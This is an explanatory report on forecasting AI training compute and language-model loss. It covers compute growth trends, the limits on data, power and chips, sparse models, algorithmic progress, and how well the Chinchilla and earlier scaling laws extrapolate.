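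Synthetic text, which is written by other models, could enlarge the supply. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that web pages rephrased by a model were no better than ordinary web text when used alone. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text did much better, and with large data budgets it reached the same loss as natural text alone five to ten times faster. Training only on synthetic textbooks gave notably higher loss on many kinds of text. These results suggest that rephrasing can get more out of human writing, but they give little support for replacing it with synthetic text.

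Token counts don't measure the quality of text. A scaling law assumes that additional text resembles the text in the original runs, but developers usually use the best text first. Text that closely matches a task can help a small model a lot. In one experiment, Meta ended Llama 3 8B's training with the training problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The model's scores on separate problems rose by 24% for GSM8K and 6.4% for MATH. The same step made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model, so gains from well-chosen text in small models may not carry over to large ones.

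Text can also be expensive without being scarce, for example when experts have to write it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) includes the price of data in the choice of split. The best split is Chinchilla's when data is free, and it shifts towards a smaller dataset and more epochs as the price rises.

### Models that use part of their parameters

Most of the parameters in a transformer are in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces such a layer with many networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Llama 4 Scout, for example, has 109 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for any one token. Only these active parameters count towards training compute, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. A model's sparsity is the share of its parameters that is inactive for a given token.

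Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, ran isoFLOP experiments at several levels of sparsity. With the same compute, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best of them had more parameters in total, which let them store more patterns, but fewer active ones, so each token took less compute and they could train on more tokens.

In these experiments, greater sparsity kept helping as long as the total number of parameters could grow. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports the same pattern for compute budgets of 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Loss was lowest with 0.8% of the experts active, the sparsest setting in the study, and the advantage over dense models grew with compute. One model in the study, with 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters active, matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on less than a seventh of the compute.

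Hardware limits how sparse a model can usefully be. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a law to sparse models with up to 79 billion total parameters, and again the predicted loss kept falling up to the sparsest models tested. But very sparse models spend more time moving data between chips, so a cluster completes fewer useful operations per day. For four servers running for five days, a less sparse model had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one. A forecaster who counts only operations will therefore overstate the benefit of sparsity on a real cluster.

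Pretraining loss can also overstate how well sparse models do on some tasks. Abnar and colleagues found that sparse and dense models with equal pretraining loss did about equally well on tests of knowledge and language understanding, but that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. They suspect that reading comprehension benefits from more computation per token, and their experiments suggest that letting the model write out its reasoning can make up for some of the difference.

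Sparse models need more text for each active parameter than dense models do. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) shows that the best ratio of text to active parameters rises steadily with the number of experts at every compute budget. One reading of Abnar and colleagues' curves puts the best ratio at about three times the dense ratio when one parameter in eight is active, and about six times when one in 32 is.

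At a fixed compute budget, the number of training tokens grows as the square root of the ratio of tokens to active parameters. If 20 tokens per parameter is right for a dense model, a sparse model that activates one in 32 of its parameters would need about 120 per active parameter. At 10²⁹ FLOP, the sparse model would need 1,400 trillion tokens, compared with 580 trillion for the dense model. The larger figure exceeds the top of Villalobos and colleagues' range for the entire stock of public text.

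## Projecting compute: where "1,000 times in five years" comes from

Forecasters often expect training compute to grow a thousandfold within five years, for example from 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP. The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Compounded over five years, the lower rate gives a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024 and the higher rate gives 5⁵ = 3,125. The forecast depends on whether the growth rate is right and how long it can last.

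### The historical trend

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimated the growth rate of training compute in 2024 from the notable models in its database. It counts a model as notable if it has more than 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognised benchmark, has historical importance or has many users. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of each notable model and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope of the line gives the growth rate. Epoch AI then refitted the line to 1,000 random samples of the data to estimate the uncertainty in the rate.

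| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7 to 4.6) | 1,160-fold |
| Top ten by compute at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.7) | 4,180-fold |
| Top ten by compute at release | After 2018 | 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) | 1,310-fold |
| Top ten language models | After mid-2020 | 5.0 (3.1 to 7.3) | 3,130-fold |

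The third row leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including these two unusual models lowers estimated growth after 2018 to 3.3 times a year, or about 390-fold over five years, which is less than a third of the five-year figure without them.

Epoch AI also checked whether the trend could have predicted later models. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Fourfold annual growth from there gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 (estimated at 2 × 10²⁵), and 4 × 10²⁵ by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra (estimated at 5 × 10²⁵). The match is close, but the fourfold rate came from data that included both models. Data from before GPT-3 would have given a growth rate anywhere from about 3 to 7 times a year.

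Many of the underlying compute figures are estimates because companies have stopped publishing details of their largest training runs. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimated a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Using those estimates to predict benchmark scores is partly circular.

### More chips, better chips and longer runs

The compute of a training run is the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the length of the run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that in the leading AI supercomputers, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. The product of these two factors therefore grew by a factor of 2.6 a year.

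Longer training runs account for most of the rest. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to them. On a logarithmic scale, a third of fourfold annual growth is 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times a year. The three factors therefore contribute about equally, and together they give 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 4.1 times a year.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer at that rate. If they started at 100 days, roughly the length rumoured for GPT-4, they would reach a full year in under three years. Few developers would want to train a model for that long, since chips and training methods improve in the meantime and a competitor who started later could finish with a better model. Epoch AI therefore expects that compute growth could slow after 2027, unless developers make up the difference with more chips. If run lengths stopped growing and the other two factors continued, compute would increase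 110-fold in five years instead of 1,000-fold.

### Who forecast a thousandfold increase

The five-year version appears in a footnote to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). The company expected "around a 1000x increase" in the computation used to train the largest models over the next five years, based on trends in spending and the cost of compute. It left algorithmic progress out of this estimate and called the method inexact.

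In September 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind who was then running Inflection AI, forecast much faster growth. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he expected models 1,000 times larger within three years, which requires tenfold growth every year. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (April 2026), he predicted another 1,000-fold increase by the end of 2028, this time in effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms.

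Anthropic put the best models of 2023 at about 50 times GPT-3's compute, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so its forecast from that year implies that the largest training run will use 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2028. If Suleyman was referring to training compute and starting from GPT-4, his three-year forecast, also from 2023, implies 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by September 2026.

The largest known runs are well short of that. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data. In mid-2026 the largest run on Epoch AI's list was still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4's compute. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the flagship models of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 65 times GPT-4's compute, but no developer has confirmed that figure.

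Suleyman's three-year forecast was thus too high by a factor of 15 to 40. Anthropic's forecast period has more than a year left. If compute had grown exactly fourfold each year, the largest run would have reached about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026, twice the forum estimate and more than five times Grok 4's compute. Grok 4 was slightly ahead of that path when it came out, so any shortfall is recent. If the largest run reaches 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, as projected in the forum post, Anthropic's forecast will have been almost exactly right.

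### Models that used less compute than their predecessors

GPT-5 did not continue the trend. OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a GPT-5 on the trend would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP.

OpenAI had found that it could gain more by improving post-training than by enlarging the pretraining run. Epoch AI estimates that the company's research compute budget still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, with much of the money going to experiments instead of the final run. Epoch's analysts expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, once the company had learned to scale post-training.

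Neither hardware nor money was the obstacle. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimated that the largest site at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size every month. At that speed, a run as large as Grok 4 takes about five weeks. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data to show that the most expensive run costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did, or hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

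Developers were choosing to use their chips for other things, such as experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Grok 4's reception gave them some reason to, since Transformer notes that it had more pretraining data than any other model but was not judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Claude Opus 4 was trained with only 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

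The definition of compute therefore matters to a forecaster. A chart of the largest run to date can only rise or stay level, so it doesn't show when a flagship model like GPT-5 uses a smaller run. The total a company spends on developing a model can grow quickly while its final training run shrinks. The loss formulas use the pretraining part of the final run, which is the part companies now disclose least.

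### How much the growth rate matters

Forecasters can also start from the supply of computing hardware, and its growth rates are lower.

| What grows | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Years to reach 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the largest AI data centre, doubling every 10 months | 2.3 | 64-fold | 8.3 |
| New AI chip capacity sold worldwide | 2.5 | 98-fold | 7.5 |
| AI compute installed worldwide, at its 2025 rate | 3 | 243-fold | 6.3 |
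| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, doubling every 7 months | 3.3 | 380-fold | 5.8 |
| Training compute, lower estimate | 4 | 1,024-fold | 5.0 |
| Training compute, higher estimate | 5 | 3,125-fold | 4.3 |

Small differences in the annual growth rate compound over five years, so that the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 50. The date of a thousandfold increase, shown in the last column, is less sensitive to the rate. It moves by only two and a half years between 2.5-fold and fourfold growth, so a forecast may be roughly right about 2034 even if it is badly wrong about 2031, as long as the growth continues.

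The projection also depends on the starting year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports an earlier estimate by Epoch AI that capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, which gives 390-fold growth over five years. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that capacity had grown 2.5 times a year from 2024 onwards. Much of the difference comes from 2023, when sales of new capacity rose about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. The newer data also show signs of further slowing, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

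The largest single site grew faster. Epoch AI measures sites by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The largest had the equivalent of 80,000 in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. Under construction plans at that time, Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee, would reach 1.1 million in July 2026, and Meta's Hyperion would reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Even the builders' plans therefore imply slower growth than the recent trend of doubling every seven months. They give a factor of 3.4 in 18 months, while the trend would give a factor of 6.

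Those plans would still allow a very large run. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision. If 3.7 million of them ran at 40% of their peak speed for four months, they would complete about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, almost exactly the size that Anthropic's forecast implies for March 2028. A company would have to use its whole site for one run and start it immediately, and the run would finish a couple of months after that date.

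### Why one company can outgrow the world's supply

If new chip capacity grows only 2.5 times a year, leading companies can increase their compute faster than that only by taking a larger share of the total. They have had plenty of room to do so. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, image and video generators and scientific software.

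OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company's computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more work per watt. The world's total tripled in 2025.

Suppose two companies hold 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% in five. After that, their compute can't grow faster than the world's. If other developers also expand, the two companies reach that limit sooner.

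The same reasoning applies within a company, which can enlarge its biggest training run by taking chips from experiments and customers, but those uses are growing too. Epoch AI finds that demand for generated text appears to be rising much faster than the capacity to supply it, so a company that reserves its chips for a long training run gives up more revenue than it would have a few years ago.

Once the shares stop growing, fourfold growth requires the whole industry to grow fourfold. Epoch AI calculates that annual spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, even though computation is becoming cheaper. Spending in 2026 is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Spending could keep doubling for long only if economic growth accelerated greatly,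 presumably because of AI itself.

### Power, chips, data and latency

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined four physical limits and estimated the largest training run each would allow by the end of the decade.

| Limit | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest possible run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
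| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | Not a supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

The overall estimate was that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. This is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and matches what continued fourfold annual growth would produce. The analysis considered what is technically feasible and mostly left aside whether anyone would pay for it.

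Power was the limit that Epoch AI expected to bind first. Its calculation started from Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which used 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the run drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But the analysts expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

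27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 megawatts, or about 6 gigawatts.

That is more than any single industrial site used in 2024, but it no longer looks out of reach. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, although spread over many sites and shared with their customers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power of the largest site doubles every ten months. Computing capacity there has grown faster than power, which implies that compute per watt has risen by roughly 40% a year, compared with the 28% assumed in the 2024 estimate.

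Chip supply depends on two specialised steps, making high-bandwidth memory and packaging it with the processor. In the 2024 analysis, 100 million H100 equivalents would support a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 22 million. That is slightly more than the roughly 20 million AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If the world's stock grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year from then, it would reach about 780 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need less than 3% of it. Chip supply would therefore not prevent such a run at the current pace of manufacturing.

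The data estimate is high because it includes images, video and audio, and human-written text alone would run short sooner.

Latency, the least familiar limit, is the minimum time each training step takes, however many chips share the work. The chips must finish the forward and backward passes for one batch before they can start the next. Developers can put more text in each batch, but past a certain size the extra text improves each update less and less. Larger runs therefore need more steps, which eventually no longer fit into the months available. According to Epoch AI, this happens only above 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, so the other limits should matter first.

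Since 2024, the main uncertainty has moved from physical supply to money. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or find outside investors to keep expanding at the same pace. In August 2026, a study of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both can be true, because a company whose revenue is multiplying can raise enough money for a year or two of growth at a rate that no industry could finance for a decade.

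### The case for slower growth after 2028

Several of these trends end at about the same time. Training runs approach their practical maximum length around 2027, and in the years after that the leading companies could use up most of their room to gain market share. Spending has grown about 70% a year and is already large enough to affect national economies. If that growth continued and chips gave 30% more computing power per dollar each year, the supply of new compute would multiply by 2.2 each year, or about 50-fold in five years.

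Epoch AI answers its own argument for a slowdown by saying that slower growth would not be a "wall". Chips last for years, so even constant spending adds to the stock. After a year in which the stock triples, that year's purchases make up two-thirds of it. If spending then stayed constant, each dollar bought 30% more computing every year and no chips were retired, the stock would still grow by nearly 90% in the first year and about ninefold in five years. Developers could also keep improving their methods with the chips they have. This answers the claim that progress would stop, but a ninefold increase is far smaller than a thousandfold one.

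Suleyman disagrees that growth will slow soon. He thinks sceptics look at one trend at a time, such as the slowing of Moore's law or the shortage of energy, and overlook how faster chips, faster memory, better networks and record investment multiply each other. He thinks the industry could plausibly add 200 gigawatts of capacity a year by 2030. This is a fair reply to predictions based on a single bottleneck, but it doesn't answer the argument about spending, because the past growth rate already includes gains from better chips and networks, and someone would still have to pay for the 200 gigawatts.

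A reasonable forecast from late 2026 would therefore keep growth near fourfold a year for about two years and lower it afterwards. Compute would increase 170-fold by the end of 2031 if growth slowed to 2.2-fold a year for the last three years, or 250-fold if it slowed to 2.5-fold. A thousandfold increase within five years remains possible, but it now requires chip supply to accelerate or the biggest runs to use a much larger share of the chips.

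### Effective compute

Better methods let a developer reach the same loss with less compute. Effective compute combines this gain with the growth of hardware. If new methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute relative to the older methods. In 2023, Anthropic stated the usual forecasting rule, which is to multiply the growth in spending, the growth in hardware performance and the gain from algorithmic progress.

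Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, or a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, the central estimate gives a 180-fold gain, and the ends of the interval give about 20-fold and 4,100-fold. Forecasts of effective compute, which include these gains, are therefore far less certain than forecasts of compute alone. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* uses an older, lower estimate of 1.7 times a year, or 14-fold over five years.

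This explains how Suleyman's 2026 forecast can reach 1,000 so quickly. If compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve threefold each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and passes 1,000 times its starting level in 2.8 years, almost exactly the time from April 2026 to the end of 2028. Hardware alone contributes only about a 44-fold increase over that period. Anthropic's 1,000-fold increase and Suleyman's therefore measure different quantities, and using Suleyman's figure in a formula for training compute would overstate the growth by a factor of more than 20.

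*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) questions whether the two factors can be separated at all. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and added published estimates for the others, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the remaining gain they could explain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which improves efficiency only slightly in small models but greatly in large ones.

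A hypothetical example shows how such a gain can be counted twice. Suppose the excess loss of an old design falls as C^(−0.10) and that of a new design as C^(−0.12). With 1,000 times the compute, the new design's excess loss falls by a factor of 10^0.36, or about 2.3. The old design would need 10^3.6, or about 4,000, times the compute for the same improvement. Algorithms therefore seem to have become about four times more efficient relative to the old design, although neither design changed as compute grew.

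A forecaster gets the same answer by putting 1,000 into the new design's law or 4,000 into the old one's. But putting 4,000 into the new law counts the fourfold gain twice, because the law's steeper exponent already includes it. Published scaling laws for transformers likewise already include the gain from the transformer design. A historical rate of algorithmic progress covers the years when transformers replaced LSTMs, so combining it with those laws can count that gain twice.

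If the benefit of better algorithms depends on scale, algorithmic progress should slow when compute growth does. Another reason to expect this is that companies find better methods by running experiments, which take large amounts of compute. A forecast that lowers hardware growth after 2028 but keeps algorithms improving threefold a year treats the two as independent, which they probably aren't.

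Smaller overlaps can arise from how analysts categorize improvements. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques along with algorithms, so a forecaster who adds a separate allowance for better data counts it twice. Analysts can also count low-precision arithmetic both as faster hardware and as a better training method. Sparse models are another case. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* expects 15 times more compute in 2028 than in 2026 and doubles this to 30 because the models will be sparser. It then lowers this to perhaps 20 because the sparser model would have less than a quarter of the data it needs.

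Training efficiency probably can't keep tripling every year indefinitely. A commenter on *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this objection. Ten years at that rate would make training 59,000 times more efficient. A developer in 2030 could then match GPT-3 with about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than the smallest budget in Chinchilla's isoFLOP experiments.

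## Converting a thousandfold increase in compute into a predicted loss

If training compute grows from 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP and developers find enough text, the predicted fall in loss depends heavily on the scaling law used. Under the 2020 law, total loss falls by 29%. Under Chinchilla's formula, it falls by less than 4% with the published constants and just over 2% with the corrected ones. Most of the difference arises because the 2020 law leaves out the irreducible loss, E.

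### One projection under three laws

In Chinchilla's formula, excess loss is the sum of a size term, A / N^α, and a data term, B / D^β. At the best split, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the two terms gives

A / N^α ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) and B / D^β ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Both terms fall at the same rate, so their sum does too:

L(C) − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the new exponent is half of either.

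The published constants, before rounding, give an exponent of 0.3392 × 0.2849 / 0.6241 = 0.155. A thousandfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the excess loss by 1,000^(−0.155) = 0.34, a cut of 66%. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula, and their constants give an exponent of 0.178 and a cut of 71%.

Total loss also depends on the excess loss at the starting compute. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the published constants give an optimal split of 424 billion parameters and 39 trillion tokens, with finite model size adding 0.046 to the loss and finite data adding 0.055. The revised constants give about a trillion parameters, 16 trillion tokens and a smaller excess.

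| | 2020 law | Chinchilla, published | Chinchilla, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | None | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Excess loss at 10²⁶ FLOP | – | 0.101 | 0.063 |
| Excess loss at 10²⁹ FLOP | – | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Total loss at 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.32 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Total loss at 10²⁹ FLOP | 0.94 | 1.73 | 1.84 |
| Fall in excess loss | – | 66% | 71% |
| Fall in total loss | 29% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
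| Perplexity | 3.8 to 2.6 | 6.0 to 5.6 | 6.6 to 6.3 |

A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 1.2 million petaflop/s-days, more than 100 times the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to break down, so the 29% is no longer a serious forecast. It does show how optimistic a forecast becomes if someone extends a straight line and leaves out the floor on the loss.

A thought experiment by Kaplan and colleagues supports judging such a forecast by the fall in excess loss, the distance between a model's loss and the noise floor. If a string of random tokens were added to every passage, no model could predict them, and every model's loss would rise by the same constant. The percentage differences between models' losses would shrink, although the models would predict the real text as well as before. Excess loss would then be the better measure, and Kaplan and colleagues thought that even a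 small decrease in it might significantly improve quality.

Errors in the compute estimate change the forecast fairly little. If compute grows only 170-fold by the end of 2031, as it would if growth slowed after 2028, the revised constants give a 60% cut in excess loss instead of 71%, and a total loss of 1.842 instead of 1.836. If compute grows the full thousandfold but only 100 trillion tokens of text are available, the cut in excess loss would be 66%.

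### Why the laws agree on small runs and disagree on large ones

All three laws give nearly the same loss over the range of Chinchilla's isoFLOP experiments, which ended at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Training compute | 2020 law | Chinchilla, published | Chinchilla, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.04 | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.23 | 2.20 | 2.22 |
| 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP (Gopher's budget) | 1.71 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
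| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.32 | 1.79 | 1.88 |

The very close match with the 2020 law is partly luck, since the two teams used different text and tokenizers. But the slopes are similar because a law with a floor can look like a pure power law with a smaller exponent over a short range. With the published constants, the excess loss above the floor shrinks from 44% of the total at the smallest isoFLOP budget to 23% at the largest. The exponent of the total loss therefore falls from 0.068 to 0.036 and averages 0.051, almost exactly the 0.050 in the 2020 law. By 10²⁶ FLOP, the exponent is below 0.01.

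This is why researchers who leave out the irreducible loss keep finding nearly the same exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published compute laws and finds an exponent near 0.05 in almost all of those that omit this term.

Leaving out the floor makes forecasts for large models too optimistic. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) compares laws fitted to small models with the results of larger ones on LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word. A power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor reduced the average error on the larger models from 22% to 6% in one model family and from 22% to 10% in another.

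The value of the floor, E, remains uncertain. The revised estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03, which is larger than the excess loss of 0.018 that remains above the floor at 10²⁹ FLOP under the revised formula. The published and revised floors differ by 0.12, which is more than the predicted fall in total loss from a thousandfold increase in compute (0.07 with the published constants and 0.04 with the revised ones). The published constants give a loss of 1.79 at 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below the revised floor and therefore unreachable with any amount of compute under the revised constants.

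Distant forecasts based on small models can be unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares independent fits, each based on 128 runs with models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor, E, varied so widely that they largely determined the distant forecasts. The same problem affected a comparison of two transformer designs. One places its normalization layers, which keep the network's internal numbers in a steady range, before each main computation, and the other places them after. With a separate floor for each design, the fits predicted that the second would overtake the first at scales beyond the experiments, but with a shared floor they predicted that it would never catch up.

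Estimates of the percentage cut in excess loss vary less than estimates of the floor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the recovered Chinchilla runs with a small neural network instead of Chinchilla's formula. They then fitted a power law with a floor to the lowest loss at each compute budget and got an exponent of 0.16. With that exponent, a thousandfold increase in compute would cut excess loss by 67%, between the other two estimates. But all three estimates come from the same runs, and the team found that their fits changed with the range of runs included.

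### How well developers have predicted loss

The best-known successful forecast is OpenAI's for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a power law with a floor,

L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

where c is the irreducible loss. OpenAI fitted it to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without using partial results from the run.

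The company also predicted how well GPT-4 would write programs. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI used models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and assumed that

average of −log(pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, halving −log(pass rate) raises the pass rate to 32%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, because small models solved them too rarely to give a usable pass rate, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group shown in the report and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

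The coding forecast may have extrapolated further than this method usually can. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests similar forecasts by using models trained with less compute to predict the performance of the model in the same family trained with the most. On the benchmark studied, forecasts of success in one attempt or in 100 were useful only if the largest model used in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With smaller models alone, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

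More recent tests of loss forecasts are public, so they are easier to judge. Marin, an open project that trains language models, published a forecast before training the largest of its Delphi models, which has 25 billion parameters and used 600 billion tokens and 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run itself. That error is small compared with the 16% fall in loss that the revised Chinchilla constants give for a 300-fold increase in compute ending at 10²³ FLOP.

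Marin then tried the same with a sparse model that uses 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the forecast as 2.252, and the model finished with a slightly lower loss.

Some forecasts of loss have instead been too low. *InfoLaw* (2026) fits an ordinary power law to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on text of mixed quality with some repetition, and extends it to 7 billion. The larger models had a higher loss than the law predicted, and the gap grew with compute. A new law that accounted for the text's quality and repetition stayed accurate.

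These results support a thousandfold projection only if developers have carefully measured their own runs up to about 10²⁶ FLOP and keep the same methods and kind of text. They would then be extrapolating a shorter distance than OpenAI did for GPT-4. An outsider who uses Chinchilla's constants is extending its isoFLOP experiments by a factor of 33 million, far more than any published test has covered.

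A given percentage error in total loss also matters more as the loss approaches the floor. Under the revised constants, a 0.2% error is about 2% of the excess loss at 10²³ FLOP, 6% at 10²⁶ and 20% at 10²⁹.

### Why loss might follow a power law

A theory of why power laws arise could give some reason to trust the line beyond the measured points. One explanation treats each passage as a point in a space where similar passages lie close together and d is the number of independent directions in which passages vary. A model with more parameters can divide this space into smaller regions and make a separate prediction for each. If the number of regions grows in proportion to the parameter count N, their width shrinks as N^(−1/d). Halving the width takes four times as many regions in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten.

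*Foundations of the Scaling Law* works through the consequences for the loss. If the correct probabilities change steadily from one point to the next, the error within a region is at most proportional to its width. Excess loss is then at most proportional to the square of the width, provided that no predicted probability gets too close to zero. This gives

excess loss ∝ N^(−2/d)

and Chinchilla's size exponent of about 0.35 would correspond to roughly six dimensions. With smoother probabilities and a better approximation in each region, the exponent becomes 4/d, and the same 0.35 would mean more than 11 dimensions. The theory can therefore accommodate the measured exponent, but it cannot predict it until someone measures both the dimension of text and its smoothness.

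Another explanation starts from the patterns in the data. Text contains a few very common patterns, such as basic grammar, and a long tail of rare ones, such as facts about obscure places. Rank the patterns from most to least common. Suppose that the frequency of the pattern at rank r falls as r^(−u), and that its contribution to the loss falls as r^(−v). If a model learns a pattern once it has seen it, then D tokens teach it the patterns down to a rank that grows as D^(1/u). Adding up the contributions of all the rarer patterns gives

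excess loss ∝ D^(−(v−1)/u)

For example, if u and v are both 1.5, a thousand times as much text lets the model learn 100 times as many patterns and cuts the excess loss to a tenth. The exponent is 1/3, close to Chinchilla's revised 0.37 for data. In this theory, the excess loss follows a power law only as long as there are rarer patterns left to learn. If the number of patterns is finite, it eventually falls faster than a power law.

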